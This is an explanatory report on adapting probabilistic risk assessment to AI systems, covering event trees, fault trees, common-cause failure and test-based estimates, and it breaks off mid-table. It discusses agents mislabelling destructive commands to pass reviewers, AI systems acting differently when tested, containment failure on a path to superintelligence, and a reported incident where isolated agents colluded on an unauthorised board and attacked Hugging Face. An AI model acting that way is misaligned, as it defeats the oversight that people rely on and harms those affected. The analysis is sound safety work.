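# Probabilistic risk assessment of AI systems treated as uncertain hazards

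## What probabilistic risk assessment measures and what it assumes

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to cause harm, and how much harm. An analyst lists the ways an accident could unfold, breaks each into steps, gives every step a probability and combines the results into an estimate for the whole system. The method suits technologies whose worst accidents are too rare for their frequency to be estimated directly. Too few reactors have melted down to give a reliable meltdown rate, for example, but plant records show how often pumps stall and valves stick.

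Accounts of PRA's origins differ slightly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces its rise to the Apollo space programme. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) identifies the 1975 Reactor Safety Study as one of the first systematic risk analyses of an engineered system, and says the space industry followed later, for the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station. NASA's procedures guide (2011) says that some of the techniques began in aerospace and military work. Engineers probably already had several of the techniques when the Reactor Safety Study combined them.

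Wisakanto and her co-authors want to apply probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to general-purpose AI systems. They object that developers currently test selectively and don't write down their assumptions. Assessors who use their framework place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, for instance one band per order of magnitude, so the results are not precise probabilities. They also concede that many of PRA's usual assumptions fit AI systems poorly.

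### Risk as a set of triplets

The usual definition of risk in engineering comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981). Kaplan and Garrick distinguish risk from uncertainty, because risk also involves some loss or damage, and from hazard, which is a source of danger. Risk includes the likelihood that the source causes actual damage. For example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on a liner because of the liner's safeguards.

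To state a risk, on this definition, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? What are the consequences if it does happen? Each set of answers forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole collection:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For an AI coding assistant that can run commands on a company's servers, one triplet might be a scenario (the assistant deletes a customer database while clearing disk space), its frequency (0.02 per year), and its consequence ($3 million in lost business). The scenarios must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same accident twice.

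Later writers made the definition easier to use. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, advised analysts to start by writing down the "as-planned" scenario, in which nothing goes wrong. This is easy for a pump but awkward for a general-purpose AI model, which has no single planned use. The National Academies add a fourth question, about the time horizon, because a probability of 0.02 is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a year, a deployment or a thousand conversations.

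In *Beyond the Triplet*, Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026) object to the triplet definition itself, using AI as their running example. They argue that it implies analysts can reliably enumerate and quantify consequences, and that its popularity has displaced qualitative judgement. Kaplan and Garrick's definition already meets part of this objection, because it allows *x* to have several components, so an analyst can record deaths and financial losses separately. But extra components do not help with a harm that nobody knows how to measure, such as a slow loss of trust in what people read. It is better to describe such a harm in words than to invent a figure to complete a table.

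### Expected loss and the exceedance curve

The commonest summary of a set of triplets is the expected loss. The analyst multiplies probability by consequence for each scenario and adds up the products:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

The units of risk depend on the units of its inputs. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, explains that probabilities per year and damage in euros give a risk in euros per year.

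Two invented systems show how much this sum leaves out. System A is an AI agent that issues refunds for a large retailer, and System B is one that switches equipment on an electricity grid. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each has only three possible accidents and has at most one a year.

| System | Loss | Probability per year | Probability × loss | Probability of this loss or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
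| A (refunds) | $1 million | 0.5 | $0.5 million | 0.71 |
| A (refunds) | $2 million | 0.2 | $0.4 million | 0.21 |
| A (refunds) | $10 million | 0.01 | $0.1 million | 0.01 |
| B (grid) | $1 million | 0.1 | $0.1 million | 0.1207 |
| B (grid) | $10 million | 0.02 | $0.2 million | 0.0207 |
| B (grid) | $1,000 million | 0.0007 | $0.7 million | 0.0007 |

For both systems the products add up to $1 million a year, so their expected losses are equal. They differ in the last column, which the analyst fills in by starting at the worst accident and adding the probabilities cumulatively up the table. Plotting these totals against the size of the loss gives the exceedance curve, which shows the probability of losing any given amount or more. System A will probably lose something in any given year, but nothing on its list costs more than $10 million. System B has no losses in about seven years out of eight,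 but each year it has a 7 in 10,000 chance of losing a billion dollars. A retailer with $50 million in reserve can pay for A's worst year, but few grid operators could pay for B's, and much of the cost would fall on people who had no say in running the system.

Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the expected value is useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who puts more weight on the extremes. Kaplan and Garrick consider "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

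The curve often fails to produce a ranking. A is more likely than B to lose at least $2 million (21% against about 2%) but less likely to lose at least $10 million (1% against about 2%), so the curves cross and neither system is simply safer. To rank them, somebody has to decide how much worse a large loss is than a small one. If each loss in millions is squared, A scores 2.3 and B scores 702, which makes B about 300 times worse, but if each loss counts at face value, they tie. More data on the two agents would not settle which rule is right. Kaplan and Garrick would rather show the decision maker the curves and ask whether the preferred design is worth its extra cost, because reducing them to a single number always discards information.

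### Frequency, belief and two kinds of uncertainty

The probabilities in the table are assumed to be known, but the table doesn't specify what they are probabilities of. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish two meanings of "probability". They call the outcome of repeated trials, real or imaginary, a frequency, and reserve "probability" for a degree of belief. They define its scale with a lottery basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before a blind draw, that the coupon will be numbered 632 or lower.

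Kaplan later matched these ideas to different situations. When events repeat, the analyst can state a frequency. For a single attempt, such as a mission to Mars, only a degree of belief makes sense. When events repeat but nobody knows how often, the analyst can assign a degree of belief to each possible frequency. Most AI deployments fit this last case. A model may answer the same sort of request a million times, so a failure rate exists, but nobody knows it exactly before release.

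The spread reflects two kinds of uncertainty, which Paté-Cornell illustrates with a die. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the events themselves, such as which face of a fair die will come up when each has a probability of 1/6. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the die may be loaded, for example, the player does not know the probabilities either.

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can produce the same probability estimate. Suppose one assessor knows that a system has a 10% chance of a serious failure each year. A colleague thinks it equally likely that the system has no flaw and that it has a flaw that causes a failure in 20% of years. Both estimate a 10% chance of failure next year, but their estimates for ten years differ. The first assessor puts the chance of no failures at 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while the colleague puts it at ½ + ½ × 0.8¹⁰, or 55%. If ten years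 pass without a failure, the first assessor's estimate for the following year is still 10%. The colleague's estimate, revised using Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability given new evidence), falls to about 2%. Experience reduces epistemic but not aleatory uncertainty, so a decision maker considering paying for more tests needs to know which kind the 10% reflects.

Kaplan and Garrick represent the distinction with a family of exceedance curves, each with a level of confidence attached. An assessor is 90% confident that the true frequency of a given loss lies below the 90% curve. Suppose the assessor of the grid agent can say only that the billion-dollar accident has a frequency between 0.00007 and 0.007 per year. That accident then contributes between $70,000 and $7 million a year to the expected loss, so the total depends mainly on the least certain entry in the table.

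Risk therefore depends on who is assessing it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles whose enemies had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. They still maintain that two rational people with identical evidence must assign the same probabilities. This is close enough to true for a plant with decades of records. But evidence about a new AI model is thin, so the probabilities depend heavily on the assessors' starting assumptions, and competent people differ about those.

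### Uncertain hazards and intelligent adversaries

This report has so far treated refund errors and grid faults as events that happen at some rate, known or unknown. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010), a paper on bioterrorism, uses the term *uncertain hazards* for natural and engineering dangers that can be treated this way. An uncertain hazard is a source of harm modelled as random events whose probabilities do not depend on the assessor's defences or estimates. According to the paper, PRA has dealt with such hazards successfully. Terrorists and hostile states are different because they can observe a defender's vulnerabilities and adapt their plans. An *intelligent adversary* is an agent that observes defences and chooses its actions to reach its own goals.

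Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) that an analyst who treats an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can rank the risks wrongly and may underestimate them. He and his co-authors still wanted to use PRA to assess adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) makes a similar division. Conventional risk analysis handles the uncertainty that remains after the opponents have made their choices, while predicting those choices is a separate problem. Specialists in terrorism risk have long disputed whether ordinary probabilities are useful for making such predictions.

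Both terms describe how an analyst models something, and a single AI system may need both. For example, a chatbot is an uncertain hazard when it gets a drug dose wrong and a tool in an adversary's plan when a poisoner consults it.

### Four assumptions behind the hazard model

An assessor who models an AI system as an uncertain hazard assumes that they can list the ways the system can fail and describe how those failures depend on one another, that the failure rates are stable, and that the system does not respond to the assessment.

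Critics of the Reactor Safety Study worried less about the scenarios it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability as they would for any other category, using the evidence that nothing in it had happened yet. This is a fair reply when there is a long record without such events, but a newly released AI model has no such record. People also tend to give a catch-all category too little probability. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* discusses this bias as a weakness of the whole approach, in which the analyst can make room for a newly discovered possibility only by lowering the probabilities of the listed ones. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people's average estimate of the chance that a death in the United States had an unnatural cause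 was about 70% higher when they judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately and added up the answers than when they judged unnatural causes as a single category. Wisakanto and colleagues see a further difficulty with AI systems, which can generate failure paths that a standard diagram of event sequences does not contain.

Last year's failures are evidence about next year if the failure rate is stable. PRA can also handle a rate that drifts if the analyst knows the direction and speed; Paté-Cornell mentions a dynamic analysis of earthquakes and tsunamis around Fukushima that followed the 2011 accident. AI systems, however, tend to change abruptly, when a developer fine-tunes the model, releases a new version or connects it to a new tool. Wisakanto and her co-authors compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.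 This comparison is too pessimistic for a model that its developer leaves unchanged between releases. An assessor can reasonably assume a stable rate for one version, in one use, over a stated period, as long as everyone understands that the estimate no longer applies after the next update.

The probability that two safeguards both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails when the first has: p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). Suppose a filter screens requests to an AI model, a monitor reviews whatever the filter lets through, and each on its own misses 1 dangerous request in 100. If their misses are independent, 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. Now suppose the developer trained them on the same data, and the monitor misses half of what the filter missed. Then 1 in 200 gets through, which is fifty times as many. PRA can handle dependent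 safeguards, but the assessor needs to know p(B given A). For a power grid, an engineer can work out a good deal about it from the wiring diagram. Neural networks, as Wisakanto and her co-authors point out, do not break down into parts this way, so the assessor has to test the safeguards together.

The remaining assumption, that the hazard does not respond to the assessment, is easy to overlook because it holds completely for natural hazards. A seismic survey does not change how often earthquakes strike a town, though it may still reduce the risk. Kaplan and Garrick count simple awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who does not. The driver's awareness does not move the hole, but an intelligent adversary can respond to what defenders do. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's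 Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that attackers look for places where vulnerability and consequences are high, so the probability of an attack changes as defenders harden their targets, and an analyst can no longer multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence as if they were independent. Even the estimate can change the probability of an attack. According to *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018), the risk analyst Cox argued in 2008 that an attacker who thinks the defender is highly vigilant will pick another target, which makes the defender's estimate wrong.

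Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that a hazard does not adapt to the assessment or to safeguards. AI systems can do harm by malfunctioning, through people who misuse them, or by pursuing goals of their own. Malfunction fits the assumption well, since a model that misreads one medical scan in 500 will keep doing so after an assessor publishes the rate, provided that nobody changes the model or how they use it. Misuse does not fit, because a person with a harmful aim can probe the safeguards and attack the weakest, or switch to another developer's model. Goal-directed action by an AI system violates the assumption to the extent that the system can tell a test from real use, or detect a safeguard, and behaves differently as a result. An assessor has to find out whether each system does this.

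## Listing the scenarios and building event trees and fault trees

### Setting the scope

An assessor begins by deciding which system to assess, which harms to count and over what period. These choices can change the final risk figure more than any later estimate. A language model that only returns text cannot delete a database, but it can if a company gives it a command line and a password. An assessment of the model alone would miss that accident. An assessment of the whole system would also cover the model's tools, its permissions and the people who supervise it, but the result would apply only to that company's setup.

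General-purpose models make this harder because their developers do not know what customers will do with them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that such a model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risk until someone defines the conditions it will operate in. She proposes doing this with an *operational design domain*, a concept from self-driving cars that describes the conditions in which designers intend a system to behave properly. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight, and an AI agent's might be a list of databases, a set of permitted commands and a rule about who has to approve what. This approach works best for a company that deploys one agent for one job. A developer with millions of users cannot keep them all within one domain, so its assessor has to pick several typical deployments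 and add use outside them as a separate scenario.

It is better to define harms by what people lose than by what goes wrong inside the machine. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. She also objects to calling a system safe because it does what its designers intended, since what they intended may itself cause harm. An assessor who counts only malfunctions would miss the harm done by an agent that competently carries out a bad instruction.

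The period matters because the frequency of accidents depends on how much the system is used. If an agent takes on twice as many tasks next year and nothing else changes, it will cause about twice as many accidents. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors set a time frame at the start and record the system's version, deployment and safeguards. They also want organisations to name the events that trigger a new assessment, such as a major model update or the discovery of a new exploit.

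Suppose a hypothetical hosting company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' databases. The system being assessed consists of the agent, its command line, an automatic permission check and a human reviewer. The harm is the permanent loss of data that a customer still needs. The assessment covers one year, in which the agent carries out 200 risky tasks, meaning tasks that give it write access to live data. It excludes data theft by outsiders and anything the agent does while the company is still testing it.

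### Finding the scenarios

The assessor next needs a list of initiating events, the events that start accident sequences, such as a machine breaking down in a factory. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the web page of Wisakanto's project, gives some equivalents for AI: a hostile user jailbreaks a model (gets round its safety training), fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, the model makes up an important fact, or its capabilities suddenly jump. Made-up facts are the easiest of these to fit into a PRA, because they recur and an assessor can count how often. A jump in capabilities may happen only once, and the frequency of jailbreaks depends on how hard people try.

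People who list scenarios from memory tend to repeat the risks that everyone already talks about. Wisakanto and colleagues try to prevent this with a taxonomy that the assessor works through item by item. It divides a system's characteristics, which they call aspects, into four categories:

- *Capabilities* are what the system can do, such as planning.
- *Domain knowledge* is what it knows about, such as biochemistry.
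- *Affordances* are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access.
- *Impact domains* are the areas where harm ends up, such as people's health or the natural environment.

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards and finally single hazards. The single hazards in the taxonomy are only examples, so assessors have to add their own from incident databases, hazard lists in fields such as cybersecurity, and brainstorming with experts or language models.

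For each aspect, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. For the hosting agent's command-line access, the answer might be that the agent could run any command on any customer's database. The assessor also looks separately for harms from incompetence, where the system fails at something people wanted, and harms from competence, where it succeeds at something they did not want. An agent that deletes a table because it misread an instruction causes the first kind of harm, and one that bypasses a lock to finish its task causes the second. Wisakanto and her co-authors expect competence to cause the larger harms, and they point out that standard measures such as accuracy mostly detect incompetence.

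The assessor then traces paths between aspects and harms in both directions. In the forward path from command-line access, a check misses a destructive command, a reviewer approves it, and a customer can no longer trade. Working backward from that customer, the assessor asks what else could have caused the harm and may find a corrupted backup, which the forward path does not contain. At each step the assessor also considers whether the harm could grow. In one of the paper's examples, a biased diagnostic model's small errors accumulate, and similar models then disadvantage the same group of patients at every hospital that adopts them.

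The categories overlap on purpose, so that a scenario missed under one heading may turn up under another. But this breaks Kaplan and Garrick's rule that scenarios must not overlap, so an assessor cannot safely add up the results. Wisakanto and colleagues instead report the highest risk level in each group of aspects, which shows the worst problem but not how the risks add up. A system with 50 separate accident scenarios, each expected once a century, would have an accident every two years on average, yet its headline level would be the same as that of a system with only one such scenario. A reader would have to consult a separate table of scenario counts to tell the two systems apart.

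It is not yet clear how well the taxonomy works. Wisakanto and her co-authors report favourable comments from expert reviewers but leave tests of its coverage to future studies. The claim that using it reveals more hazards than experienced people would find without it is therefore based on its design.

### Working forward with an event tree

An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. For the hosting company, the initiating event is the agent attempting a destructive action. Suppose this happens in 1% of the agent's 200 risky tasks a year, or twice a year. The permission check, a program that blocks forbidden commands, misses 5% of attempts. The reviewer, an engineer who must approve each command before it runs, misses 10% of the destructive commands that get past the check.

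| What happens | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks the attempt | 2 × 0.95 | 1.9 |
| The check misses it but the reviewer stops it | 2 × 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Both miss it and a customer loses data | 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.01 |

The rows add up to the original two attempts, which confirms that no branch is missing from the arithmetic. The result for one company is 0.01 harmful events a year, or one a century on average. If 1,000 companies used the same arrangement, they would together have about ten such events a year.

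Each probability in an event tree is conditional on the steps before it. Wisakanto and colleagues break down a misuse scenario this way, multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. In the hosting example, the reviewer's 10% must be its miss rate for destructive commands that have already passed the check. These may be harder to recognise than other destructive commands, because the check has removed the obvious ones. Testing the reviewer on a random sample of destructive commands could therefore underestimate this miss rate.

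Suppose the check and the reviewer both rely on the agent's label for each command, and the agent sometimes labels a deletion as routine maintenance. If the reviewer now misses 50% of what the check missed, there are 2 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.05 harmful events a year. Customers lose data five times as often as before, even though the agent makes no more attempts and the check is no worse.

### Working backward with a fault tree

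A fault tree starts with the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes. Logic gates connect the levels. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if any of them does. If the causes are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate with two causes, they add the probabilities and subtract the chance that both occur. For independent causes with probabilities of 2% and 3%, an OR gate gives 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.0006, or 4.94%.

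For the hosting company, the top event is a customer's loss of data. Below it is an AND gate, because the agent has to attempt a destructive action (D), the check has to miss it and the reviewer has to miss it. The check can miss it because its rules have a gap (R) or because the label is wrong (L). The reviewer can miss it through inattention (I) or because of the same wrong label (L). In symbols:

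loss = D AND (R OR L) AND (I OR L)

L appears in both brackets, so a wrong label is enough to defeat both safeguards. The expression therefore simplifies to:

loss = (D AND L) OR (D AND R AND I)

Each bracket is now a *minimal cut set*, a smallest set of failures that together cause the top event. D, L and I together would also cause a loss, but they are not a minimal cut set because D and L are enough without I.

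Suppose the check's 5% miss rate consists of 2.2 percentage points from wrong labels and 2.8 from gaps in its rules. The reviewer always believes a wrong label, and misses 10% of the remaining commands through inattention. The pair D and L contributes 2 × 0.022 = 0.044 events a year, while D, R and I contribute 2 × 0.028 × 0.10, or about 0.006. Together they make up the 0.05 from the event tree, but the company can now see that nearly nine-tenths of the risk comes from wrong labels. If it trained the reviewer until inattention disappeared, the frequency would fall only to 0.044. If it showed the reviewer the command instead of the label, and the reviewer missed 10% of the commands, the frequency would fall to 0.01.

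### A fault tree without numbers

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, apply the same logic to a much larger top event. An artificial superintelligence is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, and their tree shows how one could cause a global catastrophe. They consider a single route, in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent. Six conditions all have to hold:

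1. Superintelligence by this route is possible.
2. Somebody builds the seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum treat each of these as true or false instead of giving it a probability, because they think many of the inputs are too uncertain to quantify without much more research. The lower levels of the tree would need many estimates. For just one of the six conditions, the failure of people's attempts to give the AI safe goals, they distinguish three kinds of attempt, five ways for each to fail, and failures before and during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 entries to estimate.

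The tree is still useful for deciding where to intervene. For example, a review board might be able to stop a seed AI that requires a large dedicated project, but have less effect on one that emerges from existing computer networks. The tree also shows where its logic is uncertain. Four safety measures that developers might build into a seed AI meet at a gate labelled "AND/OR?" because it is unclear whether one working measure would be enough or all four would be needed.

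This uncertainty can matter more than uncertainty about the probabilities. Suppose each of the four measures has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough for safety, the chance that safety fails is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four are necessary, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Barrett and Baum suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each version of the gate. Giving the two versions equal probability yields 38%, but a decision maker should see the 0.8% and the 76% as well.

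An assessor who put numbers on the six conditions would need to be careful, because their product is sensitive to the individual estimates. Six probabilities of 0.5 multiply to less than 2%, while six of 0.9 multiply to 53%. Splitting a catastrophe into many steps can also make it look too unlikely if the assessor forgets that the later steps are conditional on the earlier ones. For instance, developers who had failed to contain an AI might well be more likely to fail to give it safe goals.

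Barrett and Baum study one catastrophe in depth, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately cover a broad range of scenarios because they argue that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. An assessor deciding what to test before a release probably needs the breadth first. A fault tree becomes worth the effort once a particular accident looks serious enough.

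### Common-cause failure

The wrong label in the hosting example leads to a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards. Engineers know the problem from duplicated equipment. A plant may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other fails, but a flood can disable both.

The simplest way to quantify this is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its partner. Take two identical checks that each miss a fraction *q* = 5% of dangerous commands. If they are independent, both miss 0.05², or 0.25%. If β is 0.1, a tenth of the misses happen to both checks at once and the rest are independent:

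P(both miss) = βq + ((1 − β)q)² = 0.005 + 0.045² ≈ 0.7%

This is almost three times the figure for independent checks, although only a tenth of the misses have a shared cause. Adding a third identical check would lower it to about 0.5%, and further copies would barely reduce it more, because the shared cause disables them all.

The hosting company's safeguards are not identical, but the same idea applies. Let β be the share of the check's misses that also blind the reviewer, who still misses 10% of the others. Since 0.1 destructive commands a year get past the check, the number of harmful events a year is:

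0.1 × (β + 0.1 × (1 − β)) = 0.01 + 0.09β

With no shared cause, the result is 0.01, as before. A β of 0.1 raises it to 0.019, and a β of 0.44, the label's share of the misses, to 0.05.

Nuclear analysts can estimate β from records of pumps and valves that failed together. Assessors of AI safeguards usually have no such records, so they have to count how often the safeguards fail together in tests. The resulting β describes the current safeguards and may change if the company alters one of them and the agent then behaves differently.

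### Why copies of a model are not independent

Shared causes of failure are a particular problem for AI because companies often run many copies of the same model. The copies have identical weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so an input that causes an error in one is likely to cause errors in the others. Copies that can communicate may also influence one another.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation of their cyber skills. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

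Suppose an assessor had given each of the 1,200 agents a 1 in 10,000 chance of joining an attack. The expected number of attackers is 0.12 whether or not the agents are independent. If they are independent, there is an 11% chance of at least one attacker and practically no chance of more than a few. If they always act together, there is only a 0.01% chance of an attack, but all 1,200 would take part. An assessor who assumed independence would have prepared for only one or two attackers.

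The messages are better evidence that the agents were dependent than the number of attackers, since 1,200 independent agents, each with a 58% chance of attacking, would also produce about 700 attackers. Isolation would have been the main reason for treating the agents as independent, and the messages show that it had failed. Isolation was a safeguard, so it needed its own branch in the tree. About 500 agents did not join, so it would also be wrong to model the whole group as a single agent. One incident is not enough to determine what value of β to use. Wisakanto and colleagues consider methods for modelling correlated failures across AI systems the most crucial need in this area, and leave them to future research.

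The hosting company would face the same problem if it replaced its human reviewer with a second copy of the agent's model. If the agent wrongly concludes that a table is obsolete, a copy that reads the same records may well make the same mistake. The company could not assume that the copy would miss only 10% of what the check let through, even if that was its miss rate in tests on other commands.

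### What the list leaves out

An unlisted scenario adds nothing to the estimated total risk, just as if the assessor had shown it to be impossible. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so an assessment that covered only deployment would have missed it. The hosting company's scope also leaves out evaluations.

If the estimates for the listed scenarios are correct, the total is a lower bound on the risk. In practice the total tends to be below the true risk but can exceed it, because assessors can set the listed probabilities too high. For example, Wisakanto and her co-authors tell teams that still disagree after discussion to keep the highest estimate, so as not to understate the risk. Readers can't tell from the total whether such caution outweighs the missing scenarios.

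No method of listing scenarios removes the problem of missing ones. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* says it is impractical to map every path from a system's characteristics to harm. Barrett and Baum add a branch called "other" in many parts of their tree. This causes no difficulty while every branch is simply true or false, but anyone quantifying the tree would have to give each "other" a number without the kind of long record that Kaplan and Garrick relied on.

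In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose reducing the number of missing scenarios by inventing more of them. They contrast AI with medicine, where regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver but know what liver damage looks like. With advanced AI, nobody has thought of some of the harms. In their procedure, one team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, and then a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and the losses it would cause. The team publishes the results and writes another story. In a story about the hosting company, the agent might delete old backups in March to save storage costs, and an unrelated disk fault might destroy the live data in June. The event tree does not include this scenario because the agent never touches live data.

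Carpenter and his co-authors show mathematically that an analyst who does not speculate will underestimate expected losses. In their model, an imaginable type of event occurs λ times a year with an average loss of ξ, and this analyst notices it with probability π. The analyst's estimate of annual losses is then too low by (1 − π)λξ on average. If the event is expected once in 50 years with a loss of $50 million, and the analyst has a 30% chance of noticing it, the estimate is too low by an average of 0.7 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $700,000 a year.

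The proof assumes that the underwriters' estimates are right on average, which may not be true. A vivid story can make people overestimate a danger, so speculation could make the total too high. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters may be overanxious, but expect detailed scenarios to reduce this bias. Their main precedent, a US government programme, supports only part of the procedure. It asks insurers mainly about losses, such as what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the probability of such an attack is surely harder to estimate. Speculation also doesn't show how many scenarios are still missing. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who know they have speculated may become overconfident about what remains.

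### Accidents in which no part fails

Khlaaf has a more basic objection to using these trees for AI. Fault trees come from hardware safety, as does failure modes and effects analysis, a method for working out how each part of a system could fail. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically. For example, if two processes wrongly write to the same variable at the same time, the cause is a design flaw that only a change to the design will remove. Khlaaf argues that it is infeasible to measure the safety of software as if it failed at random, and that trying to does not help anyone find the flaws.

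Khlaaf is right about finding the flaws, but a systematic fault can still have a frequency, because the tasks that trigger it turn up irregularly. Suppose the hosting agent tries to delete any table with "temp" in its name. The 1% in the event tree would then be the share of risky tasks that involve such a table, and it would be a good estimate as long as the mix of tasks stayed the same. But the company couldn't tell from that figure what caused the failures, and the figure would jump if a new customer named its tables that way. Khlaaf's argument is therefore stronger against relying on failure rates than against drawing trees, since Barrett and Baum draw trees without any failure rates.

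Khlaaf prefers methods that examine a system as a whole, such as the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Another is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst names the losses to prevent and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow if the controller:

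- does not take the action
- takes it when it is unsafe
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or keeps it going too long

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could come about.

The hosting company's reviewer controls the agent by approving commands. The fault tree already includes approval of a command with a wrong label, but the other questions lead to new scenarios. The reviewer might approve a deletion before a backup has finished, or might save time by approving a whole session in advance, so that the approval stays in force too long. If the agent then deletes a table that a customer needs, and the check's rules allow the command, every part has worked as specified, so a tree built only from failures of parts would omit this accident.

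STPA would identify a flaw the company could fix, for instance by making each approval apply to a single command. It does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show whether the company should expect 0.01 harmful events a year or 0.05, or whether the fix is worth its cost. It also requires an accurate diagram of who controls what. The hosting company can draw one, but this is difficult for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose customers connect it to their own tools. An analyst can also overlook a control action as easily as a branch of a tree.

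An assessor can find a scenario with STPA and then estimate its frequency with an event tree. Suppose the reviewer approves 5% of the risky tasks in advance, which is 10 tasks a year. The agent attempts a destructive action in 1% of them and the check misses 5% of the attempts, so these tasks produce 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 harmful events a year. The other 190 tasks, where the reviewer works as in the original example, produce 0.0095. The total is 0.0145 a year, 45% more than the company calculated before considering how long an approval lasts.

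## Estimating failure probabilities from tests and incident records

In its event tree, the hosting company assumed that its agent attempts a destructive action in 1% of risky tasks. Assessors usually estimate such figures by running a system many times and counting the failures, or by looking up how often similar systems have failed in use. Turning either count into a probability requires assumptions, which tend to be harder to get right than the arithmetic.

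### From a count to a probability

Suppose testers give the agent 300 tasks and it fails 3 of them. If every task has the same failure probability *p* and no outcome affects another, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures in n trials) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The natural estimate of *p* is 3/300, or 1%, but an agent with a true rate of 0.5% or 2% could quite plausibly fail three times too. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty, and it works reasonably well when failures are few. If p̂ is the observed share of failures and z is 1.96, the ends of the 95% interval are:

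(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 failures in 300, the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Over 200 tasks a year, the company might face 0.7 to 6 destructive attempts, compared with the two in its event tree.

If the agent passes all 300 tasks, the observed failure rate is zero, which is too optimistic as an estimate of *p*. The assessor can instead find the highest *p* that would still give a clean record 5% of the time. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The *rule of three* therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures, or about 1% after 300.

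The 95% is a property of the test procedure: an agent with a failure rate above 1% would pass all 300 tasks less than 5% of the time. To get a degree of belief about this particular agent, the assessor has to start with a prior belief and update it with the test results. Assessors often use a beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), which has a mean of α/(α + β). It works as if the assessor had already seen α failures and β successes, so k failures in n trials update it to Beta(α + k, β + n − k). The table shows the effect of 300 clean trials on three prior beliefs.

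| Starting belief | Mean before | Mean after 300 clean trials |
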